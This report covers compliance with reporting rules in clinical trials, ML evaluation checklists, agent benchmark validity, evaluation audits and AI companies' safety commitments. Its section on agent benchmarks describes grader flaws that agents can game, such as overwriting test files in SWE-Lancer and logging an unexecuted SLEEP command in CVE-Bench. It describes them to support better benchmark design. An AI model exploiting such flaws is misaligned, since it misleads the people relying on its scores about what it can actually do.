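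A survey by Keyes and colleagues suggests how public pressure leads to compliance. In 2023 they questioned US universities and medical centres that had answered a similar survey in 2016 and 2017. The share with a policy on reporting trial results had risen from 35% to 68%. Median staffing for this work had risen from 0.08 full-time staff, or less than half a day a week, to 0.5, or half a week. At 55% of the centres, managers could now penalise researchers who failed to register a trial or report its results.

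These figures probably make the typical centre look better than it is. Only 162 of the 249 centres replied, and they included all the major cancer centres, which have more staff for this work. The new 2017 rule, an official audit and more than 300 letters from NIH also came in the same period. But hiring someone does seem to help. The Medical University of South Carolina reported that compliance had nearly doubled a year after it took several steps, including hiring a full-time administrator.

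In the Oxford audit of 2018, sponsors outside industry had posted results for only 11% of the European trials whose results were due. After an inquiry into missing trial results, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to British universities in January 2019 about their overdue results on the European register, and warned that it might call in those that did not improve. The universities then posted many of their overdue results.

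They did not do the same on the American register. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, 30 leading British universities still had 1,468 completed trials there without results, about 90% of the trials it examined. US law covered only four of these, and no European or British law required the universities to post the rest. Some of the results may have appeared in journals, but WHO recommends posting results on every register where a trial appears. The universities seem to have concentrated on the register that parliament was watching.

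### Visibility, certainty and the person who must act

Three differences between these cases help explain the results: whether outsiders can see compliance, whether a penalty will follow noncompliance, and whether the penalty falls on the person who has to do the work.

| Rule | Can outsiders see compliance? | How certain is the penalty? | Who bears it? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before publication | Yes, but they must compare dates to see whether it was late | High for no registration, low for late registration | The researchers | 73% more registered trials in five months |
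| US law on posting results | Yes, if they know that the law covers the trial | Very low | The sponsor, often an institution | From about 13% on time to 41% |
| NIH public access | Yes | Low until 2013, then high | The lead researcher and the university | From 19% to 75%, then 82% |
| NIHR final payment | The funder can | High | The team and its institution | No earlier figure |
| Public lists and letters from parliament | Yes | Certain exposure, uncertain harm | The institution's leaders | Large gains at institutions under close scrutiny |

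The certainty of a penalty seems to affect compliance more than its size. An NIH delay does a laboratory little harm if the researcher uploads the missing paper the same afternoon, but delays affected a fifth of yearly awards, so researchers know colleagues whose money was late. A fine under the US law on reporting trial results could reach millions of dollars, but the FDA has never imposed one.

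But NIH compliance had reached 70% by the end of 2009, years before NIH delayed any payments, so the certainty of a penalty can't be the whole explanation. One likely reason is that researchers have already written the paper and only need to upload it. Posting trial results takes more work, because somebody has to enter tables of data in the registry's format, answer questions from its reviewers and sometimes track down a colleague who has left. Researchers will do a small task because a funder requires it and they hope to apply for another grant. For a larger one, they seem to need either a penalty they expect to be enforced or somebody whose job is to help.

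It also matters who bears the penalty. The FDA's fines would fall on the sponsor, which at a university is often the institution, while the professor who has the data and understands the trial may hardly know about the law. NIH wrote to the lead researcher and the business official together. Universities that can penalise their researchers, or that hired an administrator to chase them, have similarly linked the institution to the researcher. The editors' rule was the simplest, because the author who wanted to publish could usually also register the trial.

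### Why posting improved more than quality

All of these bodies could easily check whether a record existed. NIH's software could look up an identification number for each paper, and the Oxford group's website can list overdue trials automatically because a result is either in the registry or not. But somebody who understands the trial has to read the entry to judge whether a registered outcome is specific enough. Few journals or funders paid anyone to do that, so researchers could satisfy the rule with a late or vague record. As a result, COMPare still found undeclared changes in most of the trials it checked, ten years after the editors made registration compulsory.

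A penalty can lower the average quality of records. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 careful teams each register one entry voluntarily, and 90% of the entries are specific. If a rule then brings in 1,000 reluctant teams, and only 40% of their entries are specific, the overall share falls to 65%. The public is still better off, because the number of specific entries rises from 900 to 1,300. An audit that reports only average quality would make a useful rule look like a failure.

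The posted results are an important exception. DeVito and colleagues cite several studies in which results on ClinicalTrials.gov were generally of high quality, and in many respects more complete than the journal articles on the same trials. Sponsors fill in a form with a separate field for each piece of information, and staff at the National Library of Medicine review the entries and tell sponsors about any problems. A similar combination worked at journals, where writers had a template and a competent reader checked the text. The review also takes time, and some of the FDA's reminders in March 2026 concerned results that may have been submitted but had not passed it.

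A gatekeeper could easily make AI developers publish a model report by the day of release, but it would be harder to ensure that the tests behind the report were good. A gatekeeper that only counted reports would probably get more of them, but many would resemble the clinical trial registry entries from 2005 in which sponsors left the primary outcome blank.

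## Do machine-learning researchers follow their own evaluation checklists?

Machine-learning researchers complete checklists when a conference requires them, but there is little evidence on whether their answers are true. Published test results usually omit the settings needed to repeat the test, and several well-known agent benchmarks had faults that let agents score well without completing the tasks. Audits of published results probably overstate how much information is missing, because some of it is in places that the auditors' software didn't search.

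Machine-learning researchers have an advantage over medical researchers because they can, in principle, share an entire computer experiment for others to rerun. But their papers have often left out too much. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, cite a study in which Raff tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers and succeeded for 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't respond. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, which could explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that many papers left out information that only their authors had.

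### The NeurIPS checklist of 2019

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, started a reproducibility programme. Authors had to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper and again when they sent in the final version. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether the paper explained how they had run the experiments, defined its statistics clearly and showed error bars. NeurIPS also expected, but did not require, authors to share their code if an accepted paper presented a new algorithm. Finally, it invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers, and they signed up for 173 of about 1,420.

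The share of accepted NeurIPS papers that came with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But ICML, the second-largest conference, reached 67% in 2019, before it had adopted the checklist. It encouraged authors to share code and told them that it would consider this when choosing papers. Sharing code was probably becoming normal across the field, so the checklist can't be credited with much of the increase. Pineau and colleagues don't claim that it should be. They had no comparison group, and they wrote that they had no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers.

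They also listed the accuracy of authors' answers as an open question. They could check only the answer about code. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The test was lenient because one reviewer's confirmation was enough, but some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Many also took little interest in it. Reviewers noted in 5,298 cases that authors had provided code, and said in 2,255 cases that they had looked at it.

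Authors said on the checklist that they had described how they ran their experiments for 89% of submissions, and that error bars did not apply to their results for 36%. They must therefore have given both answers for at least 25% of submissions (89 + 36 − 100), reporting experiments but claiming to have no uncertainty to show. That is sometimes right, but surely not that often. Authors could complete the form by choosing "not applicable" instead of adding error bars to the paper.

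Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging the paper. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but this may only be because careful researchers write better papers and can answer "yes" to more questions.

### What NeurIPS asks for in 2026

The 2026 NeurIPS template still includes a checklist, which does not count towards the nine-page limit. Papers that introduce benchmarks go to a separate track, which NeurIPS has renamed "Evaluations & Datasets" to make clear that evaluation is a research subject in its own right. The track follows the main conference's requirements and adds some of its own, according to the NeurIPS call for papers.

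The most important addition requires authors to describe data sets in Croissant, a standard format that software can read, and to include details such as the tasks for which the data are unsuitable. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) warned authors that submissions with missing details would be flagged during review. They also pointed authors to a validator and to NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool that finds empty fields and helps fill them in.

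This design is better than the 2019 checklist because checking every submission with a program takes almost no effort, and authors can run the same check before they submit. The program only checks that the fields are present, so someone who knows the data would have to judge whether the text in them is right. Clinical trial registries had the same problem when sponsors met the editors' deadline with vague entries.

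The rule also leaves out many benchmarks for agents, which are often working environments, such as a simulated website with a database behind it, rather than fixed sets of questions. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, authors who contribute an executable environment or a codebase do not need to host a data set. They still have to complete the ordinary checklist and go through review, but they are apparently exempt from the only requirement that is enforced automatically.

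NeurIPS has also tried using a language model to check authors' checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which authors volunteered 234 papers. In a follow-up survey, more than 70% of authors found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that the assistant was wrong or too strict. The team also found that it could get better ratings from the assistant by inventing justifications. The survey respondents were volunteers rating a free service, so the results do not establish that papers improved. But the assistant did the same job that worked at *BMJ Open*, without taking 87 minutes of a specialist's time.

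Outside the conferences, researchers who publish a model usually face no check. On Hugging Face, anyone who uploads a model can add a model card, a page that describes it. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 of these cards. People filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. As with the checklist at *PLOS ONE*, people mostly added what they already knew, such as how they had trained the model. They could fill in the evaluation section only if they had tested it.

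### An agent that did nothing and scored 38%

These forms mostly cover what researchers wrote down. For agents, whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure is at least as important. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-part Agentic Benchmark Checklist to cover both.

- Task validity: an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test. Builders should clear away leftovers from earlier tasks, for example, keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them, and provide an automatic solver to demonstrate that the tasks are set up correctly.
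- Outcome validity: the grader should report a success if and only if the agent has done the task. The items depend on the kind of grader. Builders who use software tests should check them by hand and measure how much of the code they exercise, and builders who use a language model as a judge should find out how often it agrees with people.
- Reporting: builders should publish the data and code, disclose the flaws they could not remove, estimate how far these distort the scores, and give statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines.

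Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and none met all the reporting criteria. For eight of the ten, the builders had not acknowledged weaknesses in the design or implementation.

The fault in τ-bench is the easiest to understand. This benchmark tests whether an agent can serve customers, for instance by changing their flights according to an airline's rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state, which for a forbidden request means that nothing has changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline section. That is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading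 model when τ-bench came out.

The fault affects how to read every agent's score, not just that of an idle agent nobody would deploy. If an agent completes a share *s* of the possible requests and is marked correct on a share *r* of the forbidden ones, its score is 0.62*s* + 0.38*r*. The idle agent has *s* = 0 and *r* = 1, so it scores 38%. An agent that completed 61% of the possible requests and wrongly granted all the forbidden ones would also score 38%. An airline buying an agent would want to know which of the two it was getting, but couldn't tell from the headline score.

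Other faults were just as serious.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software work | The agent can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | The grader varies the numbers in its test inputs, but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
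| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Using a computer | Live websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| WebArena | Using websites | The grader ignores wrong material around a right answer, and its language-model judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |

Unlike the figures for CONSORT, these do not measure adherence, because the builders made their benchmarks before the checklist existed. Zhu and colleagues both wrote the checklist and did the scoring, so a count such as "seven out of ten" depends partly on how strict they chose to be. The individual faults do not depend on that choice, because they were demonstrated by experiment, and anyone can repeat a test such as running an agent that does nothing.

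Better reporting would not have fixed these problems either. Zhu and colleagues give BIRD, a benchmark on database queries, as an example of good reporting, but they also cite work showing that errors in its reference answers distort its scores.

Some of the faults have led to repairs. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real security holes in web applications. One kind of attack makes a database pause by getting it to run a SLEEP command. The grader looked for that command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting it in a query where it never ran. This fault inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. But CVE-Bench came from the same research group as the checklist, so its revision is weak evidence that other builders will use the checklist. The OSWorld team released a repaired version of its benchmark, OSWorld-Verified,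 in July 2025. Replacing a benchmark is slow because old scores stay in papers and on leaderboards, and a developer that switches to the corrected version may have to explain why its score fell.

### What the Evaluation Cards audit counted

The largest audit of published results, by Reuel and colleagues in June 2026, covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It used Evaluation Cards, their system for joining test results to information about models and benchmarks. The audit's main figures on reporting look terrible.

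| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | Combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric for which at least one basic setting is absent | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Documentation of the benchmark | Share of 28 fields that have content, such as the benchmark's goal, scoring method and limitations | Median of 10.7% |
| Developers compared with outsiders | Share of basic settings present, where both reported the same model on the same benchmark | 0.0% for developers, 16.6% for outsiders (180 pairs) |

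The basic settings are the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its output. Requiring only these is a low bar, because someone repeating a test would usually need the prompt as well, and might need the same hardware to repeat it exactly. For agent benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues also required the harness, the plan (the steps the scaffold follows) and the limits on the run. The plan and the limits were missing for every agent result.

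However, a setting can be missing for several reasons. The tester may never have recorded it, or may have recorded it but not published it. It may be in the appendix of a paper that the software did not read. Or it may not apply, since some commercial reasoning models do not let outside users choose a temperature. The audit counts all of these the same way. In the medical audits, people read each report, so they could at least tell a missing detail from an obscure one.

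Failed extraction is a real possibility here because Evaluation Cards takes its results from a public database that consists largely of scores copied from papers and leaderboards. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database, whose largest source, a website that covers research papers, supplies 71% of the test runs. Batzner and colleagues note that papers are not machine-readable and that each uses its own format. If the database's 31 formats count equally, an average of 23% of rows include the temperature. That is still poor, but well above the 6% of combinations for which the audit found one, partly because a few huge sources that contain little except scores no longer dominate the average.

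The documentation figure is much less informative than it looks. The typical benchmark had about three of 28 fields filled, or 10.7%. Most of the audit's information about a benchmark comes from a separate card, which a language model compiles from the benchmark's paper and online pages. The system could match cards to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% on documentation and the rest scored 11%.

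So the median of 10.7% is essentially the score of a benchmark without a card. If another 107 benchmarks got cards as full as those in the GPT-5 sample, a majority would have one, and the median would jump from about 11% to about 93% without researchers writing anything more. The 93% is not reliable either. Two of the 28 fields were empty for every benchmark, so the highest possible score was 26 out of 28, or 93%. Benchmarks with a card came close to that maximum, probably because a language model told to fill in a form will put something in nearly every box. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the cards' fact-checking step tests whether the content is accurate, not whether it covers what matters.

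Reuel and colleagues conclude from the paired results that developers report their settings less often than outsiders do. That may be true, since a company has more reason than an independent tester to keep its methods to itself. But the developers' rate of 0.0% across 180 pairs is suspicious, because even careless companies would be expected to mention a setting such as temperature occasionally. A more likely explanation is that most of the developers' scores reached the database through pages that list only scores, while some of the outsiders' scores came with logs from testing software. Reading the companies' own reports would settle this.

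The audit's finding that different organisations' scores often disagree also calls for some caution, because it rests on only 181 cases. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second score to compare. The system also has to match different names for the same model or benchmark, and a manual check found that it matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Some of the disagreements may therefore be between two different tests with similar names. One of the audit's examples is a pair of scores for Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark, 20.9% and 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and confusing them could produce a gap like that.

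Reporting is still poor. People comparing two models today usually look at a leaderboard or a table, so a setting recorded in an appendix or a private log does not help them. Public databases of results contain almost no information about agents' budgets and scaffolds. But the figures measure how much information reaches the databases, not how often researchers or companies comply with a standard.

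### Letting the testing software fill in the form

Testing software already has most of the missing settings, because it has to apply them. For each run, Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework built by the UK's AI Security Institute, logs the model, data set, software package versions, generation settings, scaffold steps, start time and what happened on each task.

Every Eval Ever has a converter that turns such a log into a standard record, so nobody has to type in the details. For an agent, the record can include the prompt template, available tools, plan, run limits, sandbox and retry rules. If a language model graded the answers, the record can also include that model's name and instructions. These details cover nearly all the choices that changed the score of the coding agent at the start of this report, and they include the two fields missing for every agent result in the audit.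 Batzner and colleagues wrote similar converters for two other widely used frameworks, HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness.

Automatic recording should help most with details that people forget, such as the software version in medical trials of AI systems. It would also have helped explain LLaMA's conflicting MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, because a reader who saw the harness named next to each score could have guessed the cause at once.

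Even a precisely named metric can leave a choice of this kind unstated. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. To calculate it, a program adds up the model's prediction losses over the text, divides the total by the text's length and takes the exponential. Some programs measure length in words and others in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 8.79 per word and 5.47 per token. The total loss is identical, but a reader who finds the two numbers in different papers would think one model was much better than the other.

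For agents, a shared format also lets researchers separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Batzner and colleagues compared results on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. Testing Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost less with the Claude Code scaffold than with CORE-Agent, but the switch to Claude Code raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. Readers couldn't see these effects on a leaderboard that names only the model.

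Records of individual answers can reveal mistakes that no list of settings would. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official ones, answer by answer. On one benchmark, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty replies, each with a score of zero. In the rerun, Pythia did answer, though badly. On another benchmark, the two runs used entirely different questions because a change in the data software had altered the order of the rows. The average scores alone would not have shown the cause of either discrepancy.

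There has been no trial of automatic recording like those of journal checklists, so its effect on what people publish is uncertain. The main obstacle is that a tester can run Inspect, keep the log private and publish a single number. Some have good reasons for this. Transcripts can reveal the test questions, which may then end up in the training data of later models, and transcripts of tests on dangerous capabilities could help somebody misuse those capabilities. A company may also regard its scaffold as a trade secret. But these are mostly reasons to withhold transcripts and prompts, and they hardly apply to a time limit or a version number. A tester could publish those details separately, since Every Eval Ever stores the summary of a run and the individual answers in different files.

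Every Eval Ever uses a program to check each submission for required fields, but contributors can leave out details such as the temperature. Batzner and colleagues deliberately required few fields, because a stricter list would have excluded most existing results. That was sensible for a new project that needed data, but it means that a result in the database may still be poorly reported. Conferences and leaderboards are in a better position to be strict, because researchers want their papers accepted and their models listed.

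A log also covers only part of what developers should report under a standard like STREAM. It can include the model version, the number of runs, the grader and much of the elicitation, but not which threat a test is relevant to, what result would have changed the developer's mind, or whether the people who served as a baseline were skilled. A log also describes only one run. If a team tried 20 scaffolds and published the log of the best, the score would be misleading even though the log was accurate, unless the team had tuned the scaffold on separate questions, as the international network recommends.

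For the settings, though, requiring a log looks more promising than requiring another form. NeurIPS already requires a machine-readable file with each data set, and it could require one with each table of agent results. A program could check in a few seconds that the file contained the plan and the limits. That check would not catch a fault like the one in τ-bench, but benchmark builders can look for such faults by running an agent that does nothing and seeing what it scores.

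## Do AI companies do what they have said they will do?

AI companies have kept some of their commitments and weakened or dropped others. By the end of 2024, 16 companies that had made commitments to the White House had published evidence of keeping about half of them. The leading developers now describe their tests of agents in some detail, but they leave out much of what readers need to judge the results. When they revise their safety frameworks, they weaken or drop existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthen them, and they often don't make this clear in their announcements.

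Almost all of this evidence comes from documents that the companies publish. In those documents, a company that kept a promise but never mentioned it looks the same as one that broke it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included letting insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do, and protecting their model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

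Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for public documents showing that each company had met each indicator by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple had the lowest, at 13%. On the security of model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and no company met more than two of the three indicators.)

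These scores are out of date, since most of the companies have replaced the models that Wang and colleagues examined. They are still the most thorough check of what a large group of AI companies did after signing the same pledge.

Companies received no credit for keeping a commitment unless they had published evidence of it. A company that kept 80% of its promises and published evidence for two thirds of those would score 53%, which is the average. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so on the other seven Wang and colleagues scored them on disclosures they had never agreed to make. This matters most for the security of model weights, because publishing details of a company's defences would help a thief. But each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so others could probably have disclosed something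 too.

Some points were also too easy to earn. Eight companies received full marks for labelling generated images and sound even though they make no models that produce either. Without those 32 points, the average would be about 50%. All 16 received a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US government. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

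The pledge's vague wording made scoring difficult. It included promises such as "advancing privacy", with no details about how much privacy or for whom. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 75.6% of their judgments. Because they gave points in roughly half of all cases, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, so their result was only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then settled the disputed cases.

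Several companies had published accounts of how they were keeping the commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of their claims. Meta argued that it was sharing information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The team credited this as public reporting but wanted information sharing to go beyond public material. They also rejected Salesforce's claim about its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because the company did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Both decisions seem fair, although the companies could disagree because the pledge never defined success.

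Anthropic went further than the pledge required by publishing a page that listed all its voluntary commitments, to the White House and others, and what it had done about each. Wang and colleagues recommended the page as a model for other companies but noted that it did not prove Anthropic had met their criteria.

Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge. All of them reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government non-public information, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the rest. The members are mostly the companies that build the most capable models, so they had more reason to do what they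 pledged anyway. As with the medical journals that endorsed CONSORT, the signatories that performed best may have been the ones whose behavior the pledge changed least.

### Three model reports from before STREAM

The White House commitments required companies to report their safety evaluations but did not specify what a report should contain. The STREAM standard specifies what reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities should contain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this standard with the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

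All three reports came out before STREAM, so what companies disclosed in them is a useful baseline for later reports but can't show how often companies comply with it.

Reed and colleagues scored each benchmark in each report separately, and gave partial credit. The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and eight of 22 for another. The Claude report reached 11 of 23 on its best-documented benchmark, and the Gemini report five of 19. When each criterion was judged by the best example in any of the three reports, 16 of 23 were at least partly satisfied, eight of them fully. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems that arise in the laboratory. Google was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals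 for its result, but it left out how well human experts had done, which the other two included.

That second omission changes how the Gemini results look. Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison favors the model. To a reader worried about biological weapons, the comparison with experts surely matters more than how Gemini 2.5 compares with Gemini 2.0.

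None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Among other things, the companies did not give a sample question, describe in full how they had drawn out the model's best performance, or state which results would have overturned their conclusions. The missing sample questions are a particular problem for private tests. Anthropic's report included 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", but outsiders could not tell whether these tested factual recall or planning.

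Security and competition can justify some of these gaps, though Reed and colleagues point out that a company could black out the sensitive parts of a sample question, as OpenAI once did. Companies have weaker reasons for not stating in advance which results would count as bad news. OpenAI already set indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but neither explained what combination of results would lead to a different verdict.

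### The answer format that hid an improvement

The o3 report shows that the way a test is run can hide a difference between models. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so the newer model seemed no better at this kind of laboratory work. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

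The stricter format can separate two similar models, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each question has five statements, a model must judge all five correctly, and its errors are independent. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly will get 0.81⁵, or 35%, of the questions right. One that judges 85% correctly will get 0.85⁵, or 44%, so a four-point difference per statement becomes a nine-point difference per question. In the easier format, a model can often find one right answer without understanding the others, so its scores may stop rising while its knowledge is still improving.

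OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI was not ignoring a standard. But the report did not warn readers that the format might hide progress, and STREAM asks for that kind of explanation. OpenAI did better with ProtocolQA, where it clearly explained its change to the format.

The comparison has two opposing biases. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time and left out companies that had published too little to score, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. But all three had also helped write STREAM, and may have been stricter than other readers. They partly guarded against this by sending their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considering any objections before finishing.

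### How newer reports describe tests of agents

Reports have probably become more detailed since then. The best overview of recent ones is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff summarised what nine companies had disclosed by 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies from those summaries. The index does not use STREAM, so its results cannot be compared with the 2025 baseline, but it covers tests of agents, which STREAM's first version does not.

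| Developer and model | Agent tests described | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking challenges, reproducing known software flaws, attacking the Firefox browser | UK AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Hacking challenges, attacks on 15 simulated networks, debugging AI research | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking challenges, machine-learning research tasks | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
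| Meta, Muse Spark | Hacking challenges, machine-learning research tasks | Apollo Research, Irregular and several others |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Hacking challenges | None specified |

The other four companies reported much less. Z.ai published a score on a hacking benchmark but did not present it as a test of risk. It told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral published no tests of dangerous capabilities for their latest models.

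Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all described parts of their scaffolds. Meta's hacking agent ran on a standard Linux system for security testing and could install further software. For its research tasks, Google DeepMind used a scaffold from METR with minimal changes, and disclosed that it had left out two of the benchmark's seven tasks because they needed internet access. Anthropic reported using the default temperature in its hacking tests. The Evaluation Cards audit found no such settings in the developers' results that it compared with outsiders' results. The companies' disclosures support the suspicion that this was because the audit drew on tables of scores instead of the reports behind them.

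Even so, the companies' scores are hard to compare, because the companies count attempts differently. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 succeeded on 96% of single attempts. Meta gave results for anything from one attempt to 30, and let the agent submit up to 100 answers per challenge. OpenAI counted a challenge in its own set as solved if the agent succeeded in any of 12 attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would have a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. All three companies disclosed their counting rule, so a careful reader can allow for the differences, but a shared standard would have made that unnecessary.

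Another weak point is that a company's reported tests may not fully apply to the model it releases. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, though it publicly described the changes. Its report also referred readers to an earlier document about Gemini 3 Pro for details of the tests, so readers must work out which parts of the method carried over to the newer model.

Outside testing has become common among the leading companies, but its independence is limited. OpenAI and Google both pay some of their testers, though they say that payment never depends on the result, and both decide what their own reports include about the findings. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after its staff had begun using the model widely. Meta completed its outside tests before wide internal use. Neither company had promised the White House anything about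 that timing.

As of June 2026, none of the nine companies had reported commissioning independent experts to review its safety tests of the models in the table. None had run a controlled trial of whether these models help people cause harm, although Anthropic had run such trials on the previous version of Opus. Independent reviews and controlled trials are among the most expensive ways to check a safety claim.

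### Safety frameworks that change between versions

A safety framework is supposed to connect test results to action. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to develop such frameworks, and 12 developers have since published one. Mistral and Z.ai both made the pledge, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is a clearer failure than most of those in the White House study, because anyone can check whether a framework exists.

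Companies can also change their published frameworks. A company can keep every commitment in the current version and still do less than it promised a year earlier, and an outsider who checks only the current version will miss the change.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how well readers can follow such changes from the companies' own announcements. It traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covered, the threshold that triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it was worded, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Rewording that left a commitment equally strong did not count.

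For each material change, Zhu then asked what somebody would learn from reading only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. There were three possible answers:

- Announced: the reader would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- Partly announced: the account named the commitment or its general topic, but not what had changed or in which direction.
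- Silent: the account did not mention it at all.

The strict rate of silent revision is the share of changes in these three groups that were silent or only partly announced, and the lenient rate is the share that were silent. Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account, and those eight revisions contained 140 announced changes, 134 partly announced ones and 118 silent ones. The strict rate was therefore 64% (252 of 392), and the lenient rate was 30% (118 of 392).

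| Revision | Words in the company's account | Material changes | Not clearly announced | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
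| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left them out of the rate because there was nothing to compare with the text. That is logical, but it favors the least communicative company. Counting all 88 of xAI's changes as silent would make the strict rate 71%.

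A longer explanation did not make the changes much clearer. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words explaining version 3.0, mostly about why it was loosening its commitments, but two thirds of the individual changes were still unclear.

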